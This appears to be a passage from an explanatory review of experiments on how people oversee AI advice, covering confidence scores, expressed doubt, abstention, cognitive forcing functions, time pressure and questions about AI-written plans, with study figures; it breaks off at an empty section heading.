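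### What a calibrated score is worth

A person can also make up for missing knowledge by checking. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes, for example, could look at a payslip. A confidence score is then useful because it shows which of the AI's answers most need checking.

Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer can settle any one of them with a three-minute check, and every error that gets through costs ten minutes to repair later. A check is worth making when

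(1 − probability that the output is right) × 10 minutes > 3 minutes

which means whenever that probability is below 70%. Without scores, all the reviewer knows is that each output has an 80% chance of being right. No single check is worth making, and the 20 errors cost 200 minutes.

Suppose the AI now attaches calibrated scores. It marks 50 outputs as 96% likely to be right (2 are wrong), 30 as 80% (6 are wrong) and 20 as 40% (12 are wrong). The reviewer spends an hour checking the 20 outputs marked 40% and catches 12 errors. Overconfident scores can undermine this check in two ways. The AI might set all its scores too high, say at 99%, 92% and 75%. Or it might fail to account for one particular weakness and mark ten of the 40% outputs as 96%.

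| Scores shown | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Minutes spent on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Calibrated | 20 | 12 | 140 |
| All too high | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Ten weak outputs marked 96% | 10 | 6 | 170 |

Scores that are uniformly too high still rank the outputs correctly. A developer who has a sample of cases with known answers can rescale the scores, and a reviewer who notices the pattern can check more outputs. The ten outputs wrongly marked 96% are a more serious problem, because they look the same as 50 others that are nearly all correct. To find the six errors among those ten, a reviewer would have to check the outputs that the AI had marked as safest.

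The example also assumes that the reviewer follows the scores exactly and finds the error whenever they check. In experiments, people don't always follow the scores, and they miss some errors even when they check.

### Doubt in words

Developers can also have language models express doubt in words. These statements are only as reliable as the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that the larger models of the time were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open-ended questions.

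Wording strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". It was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which states no degree of confidence.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether such phrases help people reach correct answers. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that expressed either no doubt, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…").

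When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it, less likely to agree with it, and gave more correct answers than people who saw no doubt. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, none of them statistically significant. This is some reason to prefer the first person, but it does not show that either wording works better than the other.

In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting wrong advice less often, though they still accepted some of it. The doubt may also have led people to reject some correct answers, but too few to cancel the gain, since overall accuracy rose.

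Kim and colleagues added the statements of doubt to answers at random, so the statements didn't indicate which answers were wrong and can't have worked the way the scores do in the example above. They may have prompted people to follow the links in the answers, or just made people more reluctant to agree, which helps if enough of the answers are wrong. With a more accurate system, the same statements added at random could do more harm than good.

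In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that uncertainty cues motivate people to verify an AI's answer. They studied this in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified an answer by reading the AI's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless. Because the reliance measure doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice, their lower reliance could come from catching more errors or from becoming warier of all advice.

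### What models know and what readers think they know

Statements of doubt added at random make no use of the information a model has about whether its answers are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They took the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Then they showed people the question with the model's answer and explanation, but no confidence score, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

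The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

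Assuming two bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the readers. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of this information came through in the text. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanations. Each response began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that sounded surer and in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence. Length raised acceptance of right and wrong answers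 alike, which in signal detection terms is a change in response bias.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, such as when a low-confidence answer said "I am not sure". In those judgments, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation from real responses, because no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

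Although participants got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most people lacked the knowledge to do better. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, they could recognise a doubtful answer but could not replace it with a better one. Recognising a doubtful answer might be enough for an overseer who can stop an action or pass it to somebody else, but participants had neither option in this experiment.

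### When the AI's assessment should be shown

People do add something when they can find information that the AI lacks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment based at MIT. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. For each statement, they were shown GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that it was true. Unlike GPT-4o, participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict.

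Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, which favored neither answer, people did better than the AI and were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

The second result means that when the AI was fairly confident, people rejected more of its correct verdicts than its wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people trusting their own information too much, and found that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. People also put in less effort when the AI was more confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true.

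This tendency to give confident advice too little weight may explain why, in earlier work cited by *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people discount a score, overstating it brings them closer to the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggerating scores, but warn that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the scores are inflated. Exaggeration would also make the AI's mistakes more convincing.

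In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements. In two of them, the AI alone judged the statements it was fairly confident about, and participants saw only the rest.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People judge everything, with the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People judge everything, with one of three levels | 72.5% |
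| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Showing confidence at only three levels (24%, 57% and 81%) worked as well as showing the exact percentage. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its confidence estimates for the rest made no significant difference. Most of the benefit of the estimates came from using them to decide which statements a person should see.

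When this arrangement is used to supervise an AI, nobody checks its "confident" statements. These include any statement that the AI rates at least 69% likely to be true, and about three in ten of those at the bottom of that range are false. Every mistake counts equally in the experiment, but where missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check, people would have to review far more of the confident cases.

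### Withholding advice

An AI that is unsure could also give no answer. In the fact-checking experiment, this meant hiding the estimate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people treat an AI's advice after it has sometimes declined to give any.

The analysis covers 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group always got advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people adopted it.

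The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the roughly 30% who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 53.3% after abstentions and 38.2% without them. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% after abstentions and 73.4% without them. That drop was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was. Self-rated experts who always got advice became less willing to take it as the session went on, and the abstentions seem to have prevented that decline. Self-rated experts whose AI sometimes abstained also reported less mental effort than those who always got advice.

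All the advice in this experiment was correct. Abstention made confident people rely on it more, especially when their first answer had been wrong. The experiment provides no evidence about wrong advice, and the same willingness to listen could just as well lead people to accept more errors. The AI also abstained at random, so the study did not test the main use of abstention, which is to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong.

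### Scores from competing AIs

Confidence scores become harder to use when they come from more than one system. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with 16 AI systems from different developers. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with their confidence and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

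The teams started with the right answer 42.8% of the time and finished with it 81.7% of the time, slightly above the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs' answers. When they started out right, they switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. When they started out wrong and an AI offered the right answer, they failed to take it in 3.9% of cases. Neither figure includes errors that a team and its AIs shared from the start. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, though there were only 31 such cases.

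Confidence scores had little to do with this success. They poorly predicted when teams switched, and players seldom mentioned them when discussing which answer to choose. When teams did go by confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time according to the main text and 54.5% according to an appendix, but the appendix's counts imply only about 11 such decisions, too few to show that the scores were useless. A stronger reason to be cautious about the scores is that the developers had calibrated their systems separately, so 93% from one AI did not mean the same as 93% from another.

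Gor and colleagues observed games without varying the confidence scores, so they can't tell what effect the scores had. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question, but those questions may simply have been easier.

### Confidence in an agent's actions

None of these experiments attached confidence scores to an agent's individual actions. Even in the quiz games, where the AI systems could answer some questions on their own, the scores applied to answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is particularly evident in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help.

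Scores that work for single answers could also mislead people about a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Even if every score were perfectly calibrated, a reviewer who checked only steps marked below 90% would check none of them, although the task fails almost two times in three.

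## Making people think before they accept advice

An explanation or a confidence score doesn't help someone who clicks "accept" without reading it. Some designers therefore change the order or pace of the work so that people have to think about the case before taking the AI's answer. Researchers call a step meant to do this a cognitive forcing function. They took the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

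### Replacing the carbohydrates in a meal

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forcing functions with ordinary explanations. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement, each from a list of about ten options.

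A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates in the photo and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could notice the omission by comparing the list with the photo. The explanation also gave four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.

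Two "simple" designs showed all this immediately, and one of them added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation, but people reached it differently:

- they made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds, with the message "AI is processing the image" on the screen;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

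Another design had no AI. The results cover 199 crowd workers, most of whom used two of the designs. They answered 12 scored questions with each design, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
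| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance on the AI from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to replace. People still accepted almost half of the wrong suggestions, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing functions recovered a little under half of the correct answers lost to the bad advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

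Forcing functions didn't improve accuracy over all questions. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so accuracy on the rest can be roughly estimated from the averages in the table. When the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw the explanation immediately removed the right ingredient, compared with about 67% of those who used a forcing function. Forcing functions made people more willing to reject advice in general, which led them to miss some correct answers. They also made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ rising from about 0.2 to about 0.5. Both values are low, and they are only approximate because they come from rounded averages.

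The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. They may have worked in different ways, though. For example, a person who never clicks the button to see the AI's advice can't be misled by it, but hasn't checked the AI's work.

### Who liked the designs, and who gained from them

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked least. Later papers often repeat this, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says the most effective designs often seem frustrating or cumbersome. The ratings in Buçinca's study were milder. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72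 against 3.91). Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs no harder than the simple ones, and the design they liked least was the one without AI.

The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who rated a system higher for trust and preference did worse when its advice was wrong. But this correlation could occur without any forcing function, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its wrong advice.

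The researchers also tested who benefited. They used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them at the median into high and low groups. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group's increase was statistically significant. This kind of safeguard may therefore mostly help people who would have thought hard anyway.

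On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, though, both groups gained about equally, from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others. People high in need for cognition had also been more overreliant to begin with (77% against 50%), partly because the others more often made mistakes of their own instead of copying the AI's. The people high in need for cognition gained most from the forcing designs, but they were also the only group that liked and trusted those designs significantly less than the simple ones.

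### A delay before the advice

In the waiting design, people got extra time and also saw the advice later. Other experiments have varied these things one at a time.

The 30-second wait drew on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), by Park, Barber and colleagues. They asked people to make simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm, and varied how quickly the algorithm responded. When it was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. A general rise in suspicion can't explain this, because it would have made people follow good advice less too. In interviews reported in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), participants often described using the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

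But the delay itself may also affect how people judge the AI. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported that slow response times undermine trust in predictions from algorithms, but not in predictions from humans. With chatbots, delays may have the opposite effect. In a study with 240 participants, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied whether a chatbot started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, the delay changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not how they used it, and they took pauses as a sign that it was "thinking". If a pause makes an AI seem more thoughtful, people could become more willing to accept its mistakes.

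*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that used ten-second delays to either increase or decrease people's reliance on an AI. When people trusted the AI too little, the screen showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the prediction appeared. When they trusted it too much, they saw the prediction immediately but had to wait ten seconds before deciding. The waiting message in the meal experiment could have had either effect, because it gave people time to look at the photo but also suggested that the AI was working hard.

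A delay also lets people answer and move on before the advice arrives. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions about written medical emergency cases against a countdown clock. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they had moved on before it appeared. In another 58, they had already answered but were still there to see it, and they changed only three of those answers. Late advice did little harm here, but people who move on before advice appears also miss it when it is correct.

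People's limited patience is also a problem in ordinary use. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people who watched a chatbot's answer being written did not judge it detectably better after a longer wait, and that long waits made them less likely to ask another question.

### More time for doubtful cases

If time is scarce, it would make sense to spend it on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested this idea in two experiments with crowd workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class.

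In the first, 47 people practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more, with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. They had been told the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to create errors that people ought to be able to catch.

People rejected 48% of these seeded errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time with either amount of time. The extra time seems to have helped them find errors without making them more suspicious of the AI overall.

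The AI was right on 21 of the 36 cases, so it made seven mistakes of its own in addition to the eight that the researchers planted. If people disagreed with about three of the 28 unaltered predictions, they caught at most about three of those seven mistakes. The researchers had chosen the planted errors because people knew enough to spot them. More time helped much less with errors on cases that were as hard for people as for the AI.

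The second experiment tested the idea on 479 people. This time the AI lacked three of the facts that participants could see, such as how many hours a student studied. One group had 25 seconds per case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same times and also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high". Two comparison groups had the same average time, fixed at about 18 seconds for one and varied at random for the other. A fifth group had 25 seconds per case and worked without the AI.

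| | All cases correct | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Fixed time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time on low-confidence cases | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| More time, and told the AI's confidence | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone barely helped people with the doubtful cases. They caught more errors only when they also knew that the AI was unsure. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone may explain the entire improvement. Even the best group did much worse on these cases than people without the AI, and no group's overall accuracy improved.

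The silent version may also have made the AI seem worse than it was. People who used it agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the comparison groups. The researchers suspect that the long pauses caused this, because they always came with weak predictions.

### Working against a clock

People who oversee AI at work often have less time than they would like. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had its own set of rules, so knowing medicine gave no advantage. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Accepting an inferior or wrong recommendation counted as overreliance.

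In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw two countdowns, one for the session and one that allowed a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short reason with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer first.

| | Overreliance | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, advice shown at once | 41% | 0.77 | 76 |
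| No clock, answer first | 36% | 0.79 | 79 |
| Clock, advice shown at once | 59% | 0.74 | 41 |
| Clock, answer first | 44% | 0.76 | 55 |

(The accuracy score gives half a point for an acceptable medicine.)

Answering first made no significant difference to overreliance when people weren't under time pressure. Time pressure sharply increased overreliance among people who saw the advice immediately, but much less among those who had to answer first. Answering first also added more time under time pressure. On these averages, for every 100 puzzles solved under time pressure, it would prevent about six acceptances of a faulty recommendation and add about 23 minutes, or roughly four minutes per acceptance prevented. Accuracy was about the same whether or not people answered first, which suggests that they often replaced the AI's mistakes with their own.

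In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the clock turned on and off every five minutes. After working under time pressure, people kept up the faster pace when the clock was off. A reviewer who learns to work quickly on busy days may therefore keep doing so on quiet days.

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing functions only on the small share of cases where they would help most. The alien puzzles give this some support. In an exploratory analysis of participants under time pressure, the half who overrelied more got 55% of hard puzzles right when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first. The other half did equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. However, when there was no time pressure, participants who got a random mix of immediate advice, late advice and no advice overrelied on the immediate advice more than people who always had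 it. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. If people value advice more when they don't always get it, forcing them to think first in a few cases could make them less careful with the rest.

### Radiologists who answer first

Experts might respond differently, since they bring knowledge and habits that crowd workers lack. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then clicked to see the AI's assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

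The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or more. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59%, so any jump in diagnoses at the 60% threshold measures how much the triangle influenced radiologists. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately and 11 points among those who gave their own answer before seeing it.

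The second group rarely changed their minds after answering, revising only 70 of 10,560 judgments, including about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, so answering first did not measurably slow people down.

For findings that radiologists seldom disagree on, the paper reports the radiologists' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Because each finding is either present or absent, these figures show how often the radiologists rejected the AI's assessment.

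| | Wrong assessments rejected | Right assessments rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown at once | 62% | 4% | 2.06 |
| Answer first | 66% | 6% | 1.97 |

Answering first made the radiologists more independent of the AI (a shift in response bias) but no better at telling when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate overall than they were (94% against about 90%), so their independence was no advantage on average. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a small change in their ability to spot the AI's errors.

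Whether radiologists saw the AI's assessment before or after giving their own answer mattered little for findings that need urgent care. When the AI marked one of these, 67% of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they saw the assessment immediately and 65% if they answered first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have been looking hard for dangerous conditions anyway, in which case having to answer first would not have changed what they did.

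### Anchoring, attention and effort

Researchers explain these results in three ways. The first is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and don't move far enough away from it. The second is attention, since a pause gives people a chance to look at the case properly. The third is effort, as in the cost-benefit model from the maze studies. Once people have worked out their own answer, noticing that the AI's is different takes little extra work.

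*Deciding Fast and Slow* expresses anchoring as a change to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence:

odds that the AI's answer is right = (odds from the person's own evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the person weighs everything correctly. Anchoring means β is greater than 1. Suppose both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and the AI is right 85% of the time, which gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in its favour. The person has noticed evidence that counts 8 to 1 against its answer. With β at 1, the combined odds are 5.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.7, and the person rejects the advice. With β at 1.5, the advice counts for 13.5, the combined odds are about 1.7, and the person accepts it.

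The same mistake can happen without any anchoring. If a person only glances at the case and finds evidence of 3 to 1 against the AI, the odds are still 5.7 ÷ 3, or 1.9 to 1, in the AI's favor, so they accept the advice even though they weighed the evidence correctly. Researchers who only count how often people agree with the AI can't distinguish this person from one who anchored.

Lack of time can't be the whole problem, because people with 25 seconds and no AI caught far more than people with 25 seconds and bad advice (61.8% against 37.5%). Either the advice swayed them or it led them to stop looking. The jump at the red triangle is good evidence that they were swayed, since the radiologists could see the AI's exact confidence on both sides of the line. Their reluctance to revise suggests that people can also anchor on their own answers. Swaroop and colleagues cite similar evidence from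 Cao and others, who found that people who answered first usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider.

The time people spend on advice is a poor measure of how much they think about it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people took longest when they had to work out the answer from the advice themselves, up to nearly twice as long as the control group. But a simple disclaimer, which added hardly any time, most improved how appropriately they relied on the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that the time people spent on their own first answer did not predict whether they changed it after seeing an AI's recommendation. People who took longer after the recommendation did change their answers more, but that may only be because making a change takes time.

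A better test would hold the delay constant and vary what people do during it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes such a comparison for generative AI. In one version, the AI's abilities become available step by step as the person works on the task. In the other, they become available after a similar delay, whether or not the person has done any work. A difference in results between the two would show that working on the task has an effect beyond that of the delay.

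### Later tests, and the effect of practice

Newer studies of forcing functions have mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases the person's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in 94 of these (46%) the person gave up the right answer. Accuracy on the questions where the AI was wrong fell from 42% to 26%. Recording their own answer first had not protected people from bad advice. The radiologists, by contrast, hardly ever changed their minds, presumably because experts are surer of their first answer.

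Chen and colleagues then added questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion, but these did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither did asking people to state their own confidence. Only 18 people tried each version, so the study could easily have missed small benefits.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a larger experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially among people low in need for cognition, which fits the concern raised by the meal experiment. But Swaroop and colleagues found only weak, non-significant links between that trait and overreliance, and suggest that the alien puzzles were game-like enough to make everybody think.

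*Who Thinks First?* adds that the best moment for an AI to help people with a problem may depend on how much time they have. It cites work by Qin and others in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time. If so, any fixed delay would be wrong for some users.

Nobody in these experiments used a forcing function for long. Participants in the meal study answered 12 scored questions with each design, and the alien puzzles took 20 minutes. With practice, people might type any answer to get past the first step, or look at their phones during the wait. They might also get better at using the time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to measure this, by splitting the effect of a tool on a given case into two parts:

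total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what the tool does to people who have never used it, and the habituation effect is what earlier use adds. Habituation can change how often people defer to the tool or which cases they defer on. A change in which cases could be an improvement if people learn when the advice is likely to be wrong. To separate the immediate and habituation effects, a study would need some participants to use the forcing function for the first time late in the series, when others had already used it many times.

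### Having an answer of one's own

All these designs depend on people being able to form a useful opinion quickly without the AI. The meal questions took around half a minute each, the student predictions 25 seconds at most, and the X-rays about three minutes. Forcing functions help less when people know less about the task. In the student experiment, people working without the AI were right in only 29.8% of the cases where it was confident but wrong, so even eliminating anchoring completely would have left most of those errors.

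People who use AI a lot may also find it harder to produce an independent answer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that even brief help from an AI that gave complete answers made people give up sooner and do worse on their own afterwards. It is still unknown whether this effect builds up over months of use. If it does, a reviewer who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer may have a weaker one to compare with it.

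Open-ended work is harder still, because the AI's text can shape what people write as their own. In Welzel and Vincent's *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote about a short story. Those who saw a complete AI response wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so this similarity wasn't a failure to catch errors.

A person who has to approve a long report or a large change to a program can't write their own version during a 30-second pause. A forcing step for such work has to require something smaller, such as judging one part of the plan or predicting what a particular check will find.

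## Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan, a list of the steps they will take, before they start a long piece of work. The plan is much shorter than the finished work, so a person can read it quickly and correct a misunderstanding early. But the plan is AI output too, and people may approve a list of sensible-looking steps without much thought. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether short questions about a plan help people notice what is wrong with it.

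### Three faulty plans and two kinds of question

The 214 participants, from the UK and the US, worked through five writing tasks in about an hour. For each task, they read a brief and some source text, then clicked a button to get a plan and a draft based on it. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions about the plan, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers then compared this feedback with the errors they had planted.

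The plans for a short library notice and a persuasive essay were sound. The other three each contained one seeded error:

- **A wrong step.** The brief asked for a report on user reviews of a note-taking app. One step was to emphasise the features people praised, although many reviews complained about lost reminders and unreliable syncing.
- **A missing step.** The brief asked for a summary of a city council meeting, including action items. The plan had no step for action items.
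- **Irrelevant steps.** The Anne Frank House wanted only the new findings from an article about when Anne Frank died. Two of the six steps added familiar themes, such as the symbolic importance of her diary.

One group of 60 people answered no questions and clicked "Proceed". A second group of 45 answered questions about assumptions. Each person picked at least one step of the plan, and on average several, and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. For the faulty step in the app report, they could answer that highlighting positives keeps the team confident "and that is most important", answer that a balanced view is more persuasive, or give their own answer.

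A third group, of 50 people, answered what-if questions. They saw "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?" on the screen, and typed a short reply. The last group, of 59, answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

People saw these questions after they had read the AI's plan and draft and given a first opinion of them. The questions therefore did not delay or hide the AI's work, unlike the forcing functions in the meal experiment.

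### What the questions changed

The next table shows which groups did best and worst. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and V is Cramér's V, an effect size that runs from 0 (no association) to 1.

| | Best group | Worst group | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions lower than what-if (p = 0.008, V = 0.19) |
| Underreliance | Assumptions | No questions | None |
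| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions higher than what-if (p = 0.04, V = 0.12) |

With groups of this size, a V of 0.19 means that the share of errors missed was at most about 20 percentage points higher in the what-if group than in the assumptions group. The gap in accuracy was at most about 13 points.

The group that answered assumptions questions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. This is consistent with the questions helping people tell good plans from bad ones instead of just making them suspicious. But the difference in underreliance was not significant, and one of the two tasks with a sound plan was an easy warm-up.

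A more serious problem is that no kind of question significantly reduced overreliance compared with asking nothing. The paper describes the assumptions questions as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their significant advantage was over the what-if questions, which may have been slightly harmful.

The tests also treat every judgment as independent, although each person made several. A statistical model in the appendix allows for this, but it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy (33%) and the what-if group the highest (58%), the reverse of the main results. The researchers probably coded the outcome backwards, which would make these figures rates of wrong judgments. The model would then put the groups in the same order as the main analysis, with 42% wrong judgments among people who answered both kinds of question and 52% among those who answered none. However, the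 appendix gives two p-values for the comparison between assumptions questions and no questions, 0.002 and 0.33, and a correction for multiple comparisons can't explain so large a difference. It is therefore unclear whether the assumptions questions were better than no questions.

People who answered the assumptions questions changed their rating of how ready the work was significantly more often than people who answered none (p = 0.03, V = 0.12). But this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals, and people can also change a rating in the wrong direction.

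### Why the assumptions questions did better

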